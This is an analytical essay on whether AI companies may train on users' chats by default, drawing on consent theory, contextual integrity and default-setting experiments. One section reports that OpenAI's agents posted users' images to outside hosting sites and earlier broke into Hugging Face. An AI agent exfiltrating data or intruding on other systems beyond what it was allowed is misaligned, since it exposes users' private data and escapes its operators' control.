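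Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, responds to critics who prefer mandated choice. He points out that people can consent actively without being informed, as when they tick boxes accepting cookies and software licences they have never read. Silent consent can also be informed, as when someone who works in transplants knowingly decides not to opt out. He imagines the state sending everyone the same letter and form under either system. Under mandated choice everyone must return the form, while under opt-out only those who object need to. He argues that if the letter informs people well enough to justify one system, it informs them well enough to justify the other.

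This argument sets a stricter standard for AI companies than it first appears to. Saunders defends an opt-out in which every person receives an individual message too prominent to overlook. A government might object to the cost of mailing those messages, but a company can show one to every user at almost no cost, so it has little excuse for relying on a setting that is hard to find.

Saunders's argument is also weaker for apps than for letters. Critics object that silence is poor evidence of consent, because a person may have missed the letter or misread what it asked. Saunders replies that mandated choice has the same problem, since it would be unfair to fine people for ignoring a demand they did not know about. That reply works for a system of letters and fines, but an app needs no fines because it can ask the question and wait for an answer. People may still click without thinking, as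 Saunders says, but a neutral screen with no preset answer ensures that everyone who answers has at least seen the question, which even a good opt-out notice cannot do for everyone who stays silent.

Saunders's other defence does not rely on consent. In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), he borrows an idea from the political philosopher David Estlund. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant tells uninjured passengers after a plane crash what to do to save the others. It would be wrong for a passenger to reject her authority, so Estlund thinks that one who does is bound as if he had accepted it. Saunders argues similarly that most people have a duty to donate their organs, because donation is a small burden and saves lives. If withholding consent would be wrong, he argues, its absence does not matter. Potts, Verheijde and colleagues (2010) objected, among other things,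 that the proposal opened the way to totalitarianism. In his reply, *Normative consent and organ donation* (2011), Saunders stresses that an explicit refusal may still be binding.

Manson thinks the proposal has the wrong name. In *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* (2013) he separates two starting points:

- Use is forbidden unless the person consents.
- Use is permitted unless the person refuses.

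If the first view is correct, a duty to agree changes nothing by itself. A rich man may be wrong to withhold belongings he has no use for from a poor man, but that does not entitle the poor man to take them. Saunders therefore needs the second view, on which only refusal has any power and consent plays almost no role. Manson thinks this position contains something important but should not be called consent.

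The second starting point is the most honest basis for opt-out training, but it requires an argument for why the company may use the chats at all. The argument for opt-out organ donation does not transfer well to chats. A transplant can save a life, while the measured gains from training on live conversations have been a few per cent. The donor is dead, but the tenant and the son whose illness her letter mentions are alive. Saunders also observes that someone must deal with a dead body. A company has no similar need to train on the tenant's letter, since it can answer her and leave the letter out.

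Defenders of opt-out training can instead make a more modest argument, similar to legitimate interest, that small benefits to many people justify a small risk to each as long as anyone may object. But this argument depends entirely on the right to refuse, so people must know they have that right and it must work. Some gaps that might be tolerable in a system based on consent, such as letting a thumbs-up override an earlier opt-out, are serious here because refusal is the only protection left.

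### Permission for uses nobody can yet name

Suppose the tenant reads and understands the notice and deliberately leaves training on. Neither she nor the company knows which future models her letter will help train, or what people will do with them. Medical researchers face a similar problem with biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for studies that nobody has designed yet.

Many biobanks ask for broad consent, a single permission covering certain kinds of research by certain kinds of researcher. Manson defends it in *The ethics of biobanking* by arguing that all consent covers types of action. A volunteer in an ordinary trial does not approve each movement of the needle, and need not consent again when the laboratory hires a new researcher. Blanket consent, by contrast, permits any use at all. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (2019)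 calls the belief that only specific consent can be valid the "fallacy of specific consent", and adds that people routinely make choices that limit their later options or leave decisions to others. Even Faden and Beauchamp, who insist on understanding, accept that a person can authorise someone to act within general guidelines.

Ordinary people seem to agree up to a point. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026) asked participants whether a woman had validly consented to give her eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 6.49 if she had specific information about the research, 5.79 if she had broad information and 4.87 if she had none. The average fell as she had less information, but it stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when she had none.

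Critics of broad consent worry about control and about how long the consent lasts. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) notes that in Europe it can last up to 30 years, during which laws and research practice may change radically. For this reason, broad consent usually comes with limits on the permitted research, review by an ethics committee and a right to withdraw. *A blank check or a global public good* (2022) describes guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences that also let ethics committees consider an "informed opt out" where researchers never obtained broad consent. Research ethics therefore has a place for opt-out, but a committee independent of the researchers decides whether to allow it.

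Permission to train resembles broad consent in that it names an activity and a company, though GitHub's extends to affiliates. Its safeguards are much weaker, because AI companies do not offer users an equivalent of the ethics committee, and withdrawal affects only future training. Manson's camera owner can call her friend when she hears a storm forecast and forbid him to take the camera out in the rain, but the tenant has no such power over a model already trained on her letter.

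Still, the uncertainty alone does not prevent her from authorising training. If the notice tells her that the company will use her chats to build general assistants, and tells her who else may use them and for how long, she can agree without knowing which future models the company will train. But if the company later used the chats to build a product that screens rental applicants, it would need to ask her again, because she had no reason to expect that use.

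Her permission also covers only her own rights. Manson imagines someone who "permits" a stranger to take another person's car, and observes that such consent plays no role. The tenant can probably decide for her young son but not for the landlord, so the company needs some other justification for training on the landlord's email, even if she chose to turn the setting on.

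## Contextual integrity and the flow from chat to training

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech bases her theory of contextual integrity on the information and the setting in which someone shared it. Theories of consent focus instead on the dealings between a user and a company. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a company might wrong the tenant's landlord even if the tenant has agreed to everything, and some uses of information can be proper without anyone's agreement.

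### Norms and flows

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where "flow" is a neutral word for information passing from one party to another. People do not lose privacy just because others learn things about them. A tenant who gives a building owner the financial details that owners expect has not traded away any privacy. But a friend who repeats what he heard about someone's troubled marriage has violated that person's privacy, even if he tells only one other person.

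A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education, family or work. Each context has typical roles and activities and, most importantly for Nissenbaum, its own purposes. The norms may be laws or unspoken expectations, and they vary between societies. To state one fully, she specifies five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
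- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes on

She insists on all five because flows that look alike can differ in just one. Ten people each glimpsing a shopper's trolley on different days differs from one company recording all ten trips.

Consent is one transmission principle among others, such as confidentiality, reciprocity, purchase and legal compulsion. It need not come from the subject. Under one American health privacy rule, a patient can see the notes from her own psychotherapy only if her psychiatrist approves. Consent also doesn't settle whether the other parameters are appropriate, such as who receives the information. When the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered, people were angry both that nobody had asked the users and that such a company had the data at all.

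If a new practice breaks an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes that it violates privacy and then considers whether it is justified anyway. She starts by favoring established norms because she thinks they reflect a compromise that society has already reached among many interests. To decide whether the new practice is justified, she compares it with the established norm by their effects on the people involved, on ethical and political values such as autonomy and free speech, and on the purposes of the context.

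The appeal to purposes is the most distinctive part of Nissenbaum's method. Employers, drug marketers and users of dating sites could benefit from other people's medical records, and weighing their gains against patients' losses might never end. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their health and other people's and so defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can go against a patient's wishes, since doctors may have to tell public health officials about an infectious disease to help contain it.

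### What notice and consent cannot do

Websites usually protect privacy by telling people what happens to their data and letting them refuse or leave. Nissenbaum calls this approach procedural because it allows almost any practice once a company has followed the steps. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she argues that better notices can't fix this approach because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that covers every flow, condition and exception is too long to read, while a short one omits the details that would affect people's decisions.

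Her main example was online advertising, which she thought only a handful of experts could fully trace. Training on chats is much easier to explain, so the paradox doesn't excuse hiding the main fact. But the tenant might decide differently if she also knew that outside contractors may read her letter, or that a thumbs-up can override her opt-out. A notice that included all such details would resemble the six documents King and colleagues had to read to understand OpenAI's rules.

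Patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand, and most people accept this. Nissenbaum thinks the forms work because other safeguards support them, including doctors' long training, licensing boards and professional codes. Online, individual consent lacks such support.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that consent would fail even if everyone understood the notice, because the data of people who agree also reveals things about people who don't. They call this the tyranny of the minority. The American retailer Target, for example, studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, worked out which shopping habits suggested pregnancy, and then looked for those habits in other customers' records.

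Similarly, if the tenant refuses to let the company train on her chats, the next model will still learn from other people's letters how tenants write about mould, and it will get better at guessing things about people like her. Her refusal protects only her own text. But this also weakens the company's claim to need her chats. Barocas and Nissenbaum observe that one person's refusal matters less to a company as the people who agree come closer to a representative sample. A company with enough varied volunteers would therefore lose little by leaving out the chats of everyone who hasn't agreed, though it is uncertain how representative volunteers would be.

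Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they object to treating it as the only test, because then nobody asks whether the practice itself is acceptable once a person has agreed or merely failed to refuse.

### A health question becomes training data

Suppose the tenant adds in her chat that her son's asthma has been worse since the mould appeared, and asks whether he needs a stronger inhaler. The table compares the flow of information when she asks this with the flow when the company puts the same text in a training set.

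| Parameter | She asks for advice | The text enters a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Her son, and she herself as his mother | The same people, without the link to her account |
| Sender | The mother | The company that stored the chat |
| Recipient | The company, as the provider of an answer | The company, as a developer of models, and any outside reviewers |
| Type of information | A child's symptoms and treatment | The same, minus whatever the filter removes |
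| Transmission principle | She shares it to get an answer | The company uses it unless she objects |

The sender and the transmission principle clearly change. Whether the recipient changes is debatable, because the same company may hold the text throughout. But Nissenbaum identifies recipients by the role they act in and argues that companies should divide their data by social context rather than by ownership. By that reasoning, a pharmacy chain that buys an insurer should not treat its customers' prescriptions as the insurer's data.

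The company could still object that answering and training are two uses of data it already has, rather than two flows. None of the five parameters covers use. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, urged her to add it, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Adding it would leave little doubt that training differs from answering. European data protection law has a related rule, purpose limitation, but KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Disclosure* that the legal idea of a purpose does not correspond neatly to Nissenbaum's parameters.

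Because of these changes, the training flow needs a justification, and it might have one. Future users would get slightly better answers and the company a better product, while the mother and son would face a small risk of exposure. The company's case is weaker on values because it relies on a choice the mother may not know she made.

The purposes of health advice give reasons both for and against training on users' questions. Good advice depends on candour, and a parent who expects strangers to read her question may leave out the symptom that matters. But training on real questions might also improve the advice. A company that filters such chats carefully and uses them to improve medical answers therefore has a better case than one that puts them into a general training set. Training also poses a risk to people who use the next model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even harmless,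 high-quality data can make a model worse at following contextual privacy norms when used for further training.

Asking the mother for explicit agreement would improve only the last row of the table. The subject would still be a child, and the text would still move from a request for advice to product development. That might be fine if the company handled it well, but her agreement alone would not be enough.

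### The images that left OpenAI's systems

In September 2026, some users' data went much further than any notice had suggested. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that, according to OpenAI, some of its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The company found 53 cases in which images that users had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites as unlisted links. The images came from users whose data was eligible for training because they had not opted out. OpenAI worked with the hosts to remove most of the images, but some were still online when Mills reported the story.

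In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipients were now the hosting companies and anyone with the link, and it is hard to name any transmission principle. Nobody had asked the users, and the agents were not meant to post the images. The incident came to light in a wider review that began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in the year.

This doesn't show that training itself violates privacy, since any store of personal data can leak, and 53 instances is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But the default did affect who was exposed. OpenAI leaves business data out of training by default, so a company's images would normally not have been in the material involved, while those of an individual who had never opened the settings could have been.

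Even someone who read the notice and deliberately left the setting on agreed at most to help improve a model. KC and colleagues suggest a graded view that fits this case well. They think a company already needs a legal justification when its model memorises personal information, and that the harm becomes more serious when people can access or infer that information outside its original context.

### People who are only mentioned

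The landlord received no notice and has no opt-out setting. A consent screen is shown to the person typing, who is often not the person the text is about. Nissenbaum lists sender and subject separately, so anyone who applies her five parameters has to consider the landlord too.

Ordinary norms let a tenant show a landlord's email to a friend or a housing adviser, and pasting it into an assistant to get help with a reply seems much the same. Training on that conversation passes the email to another recipient, one the landlord never had in mind. KC and colleagues describe how a series of such steps can cause what they call compositional harm. Someone tells a friend a secret, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation may be unremarkable, but the secret ends up where it can do damage. They warn that a reviewer who checks one step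 or one company at a time will miss this harm.

In their main example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare a past diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's memory feature carries facts from one chat to another, and its draft answers mention regular hospital check-ups but never cancer. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. Memory differs from training because a user can usually view and delete a saved memory but can't do the same with a model's weights. A similar chain of events could start when a daughter tells an assistant about her father's illness.

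A company cannot reasonably ask everyone its users mention for consent. People talk about others all the time, so requiring their consent would rule out training on almost any natural conversation. Existing norms allow people to discuss their landlords and relatives without asking them, but limit where the information goes next. A company that trains on chats therefore has to protect third parties by other means, such as leaving pasted emails and uploaded documents out of training or dropping chats about another person's health.

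Switching from opt-out to opt-in would not help the landlord, who depends mainly on filtering. That makes it more serious that OpenAI and Anthropic give no error rates for their filters.

### Whether assistants have norms yet

This analysis assumes that there are already norms that training could violate. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, doubts that this assumption holds for technologies that disrupt norms. In Nissenbaum's theory, norms get their authority from the context in which they developed. If a technology creates a new context, its norms have not formed yet, and norms borrowed from other contexts lack that authority. Prégent concludes that the theory can judge such technologies only in hindsight.

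Nissenbaum's main example is web search, which she compares to using a library. Librarians keep borrowing records strictly confidential, and she infers that search companies should treat search histories the same way. Prégent replies that someone could equally compare the web to newspapers, television or the Yellow Pages, which operate on open access, and find nothing wrong with tracking searches. Even someone who accepts the library comparison has to choose which norm to follow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act let the American government obtain library records, and someone worried about security might have preferred that rule to the librarians' confidentiality.

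It is even less clear what an assistant resembles. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They judged the same disclosure in opposite ways, depending on whether they were thinking of a patient, nonjudgmental listener or of a company that stores data. As a result, some told the assistant more than they would tell a person, and others told it less.

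However, most of the possible comparisons suggest that companies should not train on conversations. If an assistant is like a confidant, it should keep the secret. If it is like a tool, its maker should not see the text, just as a pen manufacturer never reads the letters people write. The comparison with a search engine is less clear, because search companies and librarians disagree about what searchers are owed. Nissenbaum also thinks a company invites people to judge it by what it calls its product. If the product is called an assistant, the relevant comparison is a human assistant, who would probably be fired for passing on the boss's letters to improve a training course.

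Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, recommend building assistants for particular applications and testing privacy tools separately in each context. A general-purpose assistant corrects grammar, summarises confidential reports and answers medical questions, so no single privacy rule suits all its uses. Yet of the 31 papers they reviewed on protecting what users type into language models, more than three-quarters proposed methods meant for every use, and all 11 of the public tools they examined were for general chatbot use. Their paper is not about training, but a single training switch has the same defect, because it treats a question about a recipe and one about a cancer scare alike.

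On this view, the relevant norms come from what the user is doing. Nissenbaum similarly refused to treat the internet as a context of its own. Where an activity has no clear precedent, she recommends starting from its purposes and deriving suitable norms from them. For example, if a politician's website invites citizens to talk back, harvesting data about visitors would discourage the frank discussion the site exists to encourage. By 2019 she had also concluded that a practice can be evaluated without comparing it to an older one. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) similarly argues that people who treat AI as new ethical ground may encourage developers to disregard norms that already exist where AI is used.

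Prégent anticipates the appeal to purposes and replies that people disagree about those too. Someone could argue, she says, that American healthcare mainly serves efficiency and the rapid sale of new drugs. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects the theory to produce one right answer. It is weaker in the tenant's case, since nearly any account of what a worried parent wants from health advice will include candour.

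In *Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that existing work on language models applies contextual integrity without its basic tenets, which could lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. Surveys alone won't supply the norms that the theory requires. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues found that ChatGPT users' judgements depended on consent and anonymisation but not detectably on the recipient or purpose, which fits poorly with a theory that gives weight to all four.

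### When a habit becomes a norm

Because Nissenbaum favours established norms, critics worry that she favours whatever people are used to. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, discusses a defence that Elizabeth O'Neill bases on Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. He has some sympathy for this caution, but points out that norms can survive because they serve the powerful, and that changing them too slowly is sometimes the greater danger. He also thinks that technologies that blur contexts, such as social media, may need entirely new norms.

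Nissenbaum admits that critical theorists may find her trust in settled norms naive. She hopes that comparing interests, values and purposes will expose an unjust convention as readily as it reveals a fair compromise. Her presumption in favor of settled norms currently helps users in the case of training, because the older expectation is that a request for help stays between the parties. It may stop helping them once training on chats becomes the custom.

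Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, thinks companies would benefit from this. He imagines neutral judges applying the theory to disputes between companies and individuals, with each side describing the context to suit itself. Google, for example, would call the people who search its site customers rather than researchers in a library. A company that lost could bring back the practice in a modified form, and if it won, the practice could gradually become part of the social background that later judges treat as the norm. Diamantis does not claim that other theories would do better, but he notes that under a consent theory an undisclosed practice is at least a clear violation.

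AI companies' strongest answer to Nissenbaum is probably that the custom already exists, since businesses have always learned from their customers and a doctor learns from every patient without asking permission. But the doctor learns under a duty of confidentiality, and the patient knows it. The companies' conduct also suggests that training was not part of the ordinary bargain. Until they changed their terms, Anthropic and GitHub promised not to train on customers' data by default, and both still exclude business customers. These promises would have made little sense if improving a service obviously included training on what customers write.

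A company can change its terms much faster than it can change people's expectations. Nissenbaum complains that service providers use privacy policies to claim a right to people's data unilaterally. If most users have not noticed the new terms, their continued use of the product is weak evidence that they have accepted a new norm. That evidence may look stronger to a court in ten years, when training on chats has become routine, even if users know no more about it then than they do now.

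## Experiments on default settings

Some users may leave a training switch on only because it was already on, and would have left it off if it had started off. When most users leave it on, the company can still say that they are happy with it. Researchers can separate users who want the switch on from those who just keep the default by asking randomly chosen people the same question, with one answer preset for some and the opposite answer preset for others. If everyone chose what they wanted, the preset answer would make no difference.

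### Permission to send more surveys

In an early test of default settings for contact permission, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002, *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*) asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. One group saw an empty box labelled "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% ticked it. Another saw an empty box labelled "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 3.7% ticked it, so 96.3% stayed on the list.

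The gap between 48.2% and 96.3% overstates the effect of the default, because the wording changed too. Two more groups saw the same labels with the box already ticked. With "Notify me", 48.2% participated when the box was empty and 73.8% when it was ticked. With "Do NOT notify me", 69.2% participated when the box was ticked and 96.3% when it was empty. Changing only the default changed participation by 25.6 percentage points under the first label and 27.1 under the second. Only about 70 people saw each version, so either figure could easily be off by ten points or more.

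A second experiment, with 235 people, used "Yes" and "No" buttons so the form could leave both unselected. Under the positive label, 59.9% agreed when "No" was preset and 89.2% agreed when "Yes" was preset. When neither was preset and people had to answer, 88.5% agreed. Most of those who left "No" in place would apparently have said yes if the form had made them choose.

Johnson and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because their participants had already volunteered for surveys. They recommend asking without a preset answer, and point out that a website, unlike a paper form, can require a reply. They found no sign that experienced or better-educated internet users were less affected, though samples this small could miss a moderate difference.

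### Organ donation and a larger replication

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University asked people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did. Participants could switch with one click, so effort can hardly explain the difference.

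Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the organ donation experiment and the second survey experiment with 1,920 Americans in *Defaults versus framing*. The organ donation default again increased agreement, but by less than in the original experiment. Under opt-in, 62.5% agreed to donate, compared with 69.7% when nothing was preset and 73.5% under opt-out.

The default for survey invitations had no overall effect, with 61.1% agreeing under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. Under the positive label, slightly fewer people agreed under opt-in (88.6%) than under opt-out (93.1%), and under the negative label this gap was reversed. The label mattered far more than the default. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the original samples, about 39 people per version, may have been too small to give reliable results. The participants may also have differed. The new ones came from Amazon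 Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, including surveys, so most of them probably wanted to hear about more surveys already, and the default could have changed few answers.

### How many people follow the default

These experiments allow a simple calculation of what silence reveals. Let $x$ be the fraction of people who agree under opt-in, and $y$ the fraction who refuse under opt-out. Those in $x$ acted to say yes, and those in $y$ acted to say no. The rest end up wherever the default puts them:

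$$\text{followers} = 1 - x - y$$

For the two unchecked boxes in the 2002 experiment, this gives 1 − 0.482 − 0.037 = 0.481. About 48% of people seem to have agreed under one arrangement and refused under the other by doing nothing in both cases. They may well have had a preference, but the record doesn't show it.

The calculation rests on three assumptions. The two groups must be alike, which random assignment ensures. The questions must differ only in the default, and this fails for the two empty boxes because their labels also differ. Finally, there must be nobody who would reject whichever answer was preset. Any such person would count towards both $x$ and $y$, making the true share of followers higher than the formula gives.

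The table applies the formula to each pair. The last column shows how many of the people who stayed in under opt-out did so only because of the default.

| Question | Agreed under opt-in ($x$) | Stayed in under opt-out ($1-y$) | Followed the default | Followers among those who stayed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey invitations, label also changed (2002) | 48.2% | 96.3% | 48.1% | 50% |
| Survey invitations, "Notify me" (2002) | 48.2% | 73.8% | 25.6% | 35% |
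| Survey invitations, "Do NOT notify me" (2002) | 69.2% | 96.3% | 27.1% | 28% |
| Organ donation (2003) | 42% | 82% | 40% | 49% |
| Organ donation, repeated (2023) | 62.5% | 73.5% | 11% | 15% |

A company can reply that most followers would have agreed if it had asked them. Results from the groups with no default partly support this. In the 2023 organ donation experiment, agreement was 7.2 points higher with the neutral question than with a default of no, and 11 points higher with a default of yes, so about two-thirds of the followers would probably have said yes. In the second experiment of 2002, nearly all followers would have, at least under the positive label.

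But this is a better argument for asking users than for presuming their consent. If most people who follow the default would say yes, the company would lose little data by asking a neutral question. If most would say no, the company is collecting data from people who would refuse.

### The average of 58 datasets

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and topics including pensions, organ donation and vaccination. On average, people chose an option more often when it was preset (opt-out) than when they had to select it (opt-in). The difference was 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions, or 0.63 in a model that allowed for several results coming from the same article. In studies with yes-or-no answers, the gap averaged about 27 percentage points, close to the effect of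 changing only the default in the 2002 study.

The results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 studies, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found none, and two found an effect in the opposite direction. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation and that real differences between the studies explain the rest. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices. Whether researchers ran the study in a laboratory or in the field made no detectable difference.

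Averages like this can be too high because journals tend to publish striking results and reject dull ones. To check for this, Jachimowicz and colleagues plotted each result against its precision. Results from small studies vary widely but should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some went unpublished. One method estimated that eight studies were missing, but on the side of larger effects, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. A second test found no significant gap. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution because such tests can mislead when studies differ this much.

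Other evidence suggests that the published effects are too large. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a comparison in which American "Nudge Units", teams that test small changes to how choices are presented, found smaller effects than academic journals report. In their own repeat of an organ donation experiment, the researchers found an effect of 11 points, compared with 40 in the original study. The default effect seems real, but 27 points may be too high an estimate for a new case.

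### Why people keep the preset option

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why people keep default settings. Keeping the preset answer takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the form, or treat it as something they already have, so that switching feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues call this last explanation endowment.

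Two trained coders tested these explanations by rating how strongly each explanation was likely to apply to each study, given its design. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few experiments varied it. In real systems it varies greatly. Chile, for example, first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The coders also had only descriptions of the studies to judge from, because most researchers had never asked participants why they kept the default.

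Whether keeping the default can count as consent depends partly on why the user keeps it. A user who knows about the training switch and doesn't bother to change it may well meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, because objecting would have been easy. One who leaves it on because she takes it as advice has at least thought about the question, but she is trusting a company that benefits from the setting it recommends. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. A sense of ownership over the current setting is the weakest sign of agreement, because it would have favored the opposite setting just as much if that had been the default.

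Participants in these experiments were shown the question, whereas the tenant never saw the switch. A switch deep in the settings should lead even more people to keep the default, because those who don't know they have a choice will keep it too.

Defaults also seem to have more influence when people are in a hurry. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and found that a preset answer in favour of acting gained more support when people had little time to decide. Someone who is trying to get to her work when a pop-up appears is probably in a similar hurry.

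### A week of cookie banners

The most realistic evidence on privacy settings comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a study of cookies, the small files that let a website recognise its visitors and often let advertisers track them. American users of the Chrome browser installed an extension that showed its own cookie banner when they first visited a website. The extension passed their answer on to the site where it could, so their choices had real consequences. The main analysis covers 563 people.

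Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, from Facebook to a small weather site, and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension picked one of six banners at random. Every banner had an X in the corner, which closed it without an answer and left the site's default in place. In the United States, that default is usually to accept all cookies.

The baseline banner listed "Settings", "Accept" and "Reject" without steering people towards accepting or rejecting. With this banner, acceptance was 65% on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing. The table covers the week of ordinary browsing. The baseline row gives shares, and the other rows give the change from baseline in percentage points.

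| Buttons, from top to bottom | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, Accept, Reject (baseline) | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Accept, Settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| Reject, Settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| Accept, Reject, Settings | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Reject, Accept, Settings | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| Accept in colour; Reject and Settings in grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

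Changing a button's position or colour had little effect, but moving it behind "Settings" had a large one. Without a "Reject" button on the first screen, rejection fell by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, about two-thirds of its baseline level, and by 17.8 points on the assigned sites, from a baseline of 24%. When the "Accept" button was missing instead, acceptance fell by more than 40 points, and most of those people closed the banner rather than look for the button. Whether they preferred to accept or reject, people gave up that choice to avoid one extra click, which added about four seconds, more than half the time they normally spent on a banner.

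Closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing, so the site's default often determined whether cookies were accepted. Many people were wrong about that default. In the final survey, 52.2% thought that closing the banner rejected cookies, 21.7% thought that it accepted them, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Farronato and colleagues used these beliefs and people's choices to estimate that 30% of users meant to reject cookies in ordinary browsing, although only 14% clicked "Reject". A company that treated a closed banner as agreement would have misread many of the users who meant to reject cookies but did not click "Reject".

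Simmons holds that tacit consent requires people to know how to object, but about half the participants thought that not answering counted as objecting, when on most American sites it counts as accepting. They had all just seen a question about cookies, so seeing the question is not enough for tacit consent if people misunderstand what silence means.

### Which default leaves people better off

Farronato and colleagues also asked which arrangement serves users best. They built a statistical model from people's choices and sorted users into three types: 45% who like to accept cookies, 18% who strongly dislike sharing data, and 37% who decide case by case. They then valued each arrangement in US dollars per week, using participants' incomes to price the time that banners take. Only the differences between the amounts below are meaningful.

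| Arrangement | Average user | Users who dislike sharing |
|---|---|---|
| No "Reject" button on the first screen; closing means accepting (common in the US) | 2.03 | −2.63 |
| All options shown; closing means rejecting (the European norm) | 2.58 | 0.91 |
| All options shown; closing means accepting | 2.65 | −0.12 |
| The same, and users know what closing means | 2.89 | 0.60 |
| One choice for the whole browser | 6.63 | 5.03 |

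Among banners that ask on every site, the best one for the average user shows all the options clearly and treats closing the banner as acceptance. This is a serious point in favour of opt-out. Most people in the study were willing to share data, so accepting by default gave more people what they wanted and spared them a decision.

The advantage over the European norm is only seven cents a week, however, and users who dislike sharing lose about a dollar. The paper is also inconsistent about what people thought closing the banner did. Its description of the model says 52% expected acceptance and 22% expected rejection, which reverses the figures given elsewhere. If that is more than a slip in the text, the ranking of two arrangements this close could change. Clear options matter more than the default, since either clear banner is better than the common American one by more than 50 cents.

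A single choice for the whole browser beats every banner because it saves time. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a baseline banner and visited about 53 different sites a week. If every site showed a banner, answering them would take six and a half minutes a week, worth about four dollars at the average American wage. Even people who would have answered differently on different sites were better off with the single choice. Farronato and colleagues calculate that banners would have to take 0.64 seconds each to match a browser-wide setting. The estimate assumes that everyone answers the browser's question and that its design does not steer them. In the same study, 62.4% of participants said they preferred such a tool, and 13.4% preferred choosing site by site.

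Saving time is a much weaker argument for presetting a training switch, because an assistant needs to ask its user only once, or perhaps once a year, rather than 53 times a week. If the tenant answered a neutral question as quickly as people answered cookie banners, it would take about seven cents' worth of her time.

Cookies also benefit visitors, for example by letting a site remember their preferences, whereas the gains from training on a chat go mostly to the company and to other users. People in the experiment were more reluctant to accept cookies on adult, political and government websites, which suggests that they would be more careful with an intimate chat than with a shopping site. They had also agreed to be paid $7.50 to install an extension that recorded their browsing, so they may have been less concerned about their data than most people. The model also leaves out how one person's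 choice affects others, so it would not include the landlord.

Better design can also reduce the data companies collect. In an earlier version of the study, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), Farronato and colleagues estimated that the banner that served users best would reduce consent rates by 17% compared with the most common one.

### The missing experiment on training

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an AI assistant's training setting is on or off by default. In a related study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers moved ChatGPT's training and memory controls into a side panel where participants could find them more easily. They were studying how people reason about privacy and did not set out to compare defaults.

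Website owners can tell AI developers not to train on their pages by adding a line to a file called robots.txt. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) examined how common these opt-outs are in several countries and who sets them. On the Czech and Slovak lists, about three-quarters of the opt-outs came from a single decision by a dominant platform to switch them on by default. The study was observational, but it shows that a default can inflate refusals as well as agreement. Cookie experiments found a similar effect of defaults. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), a privacy-friendly default roughly halved the odds that people agreed.

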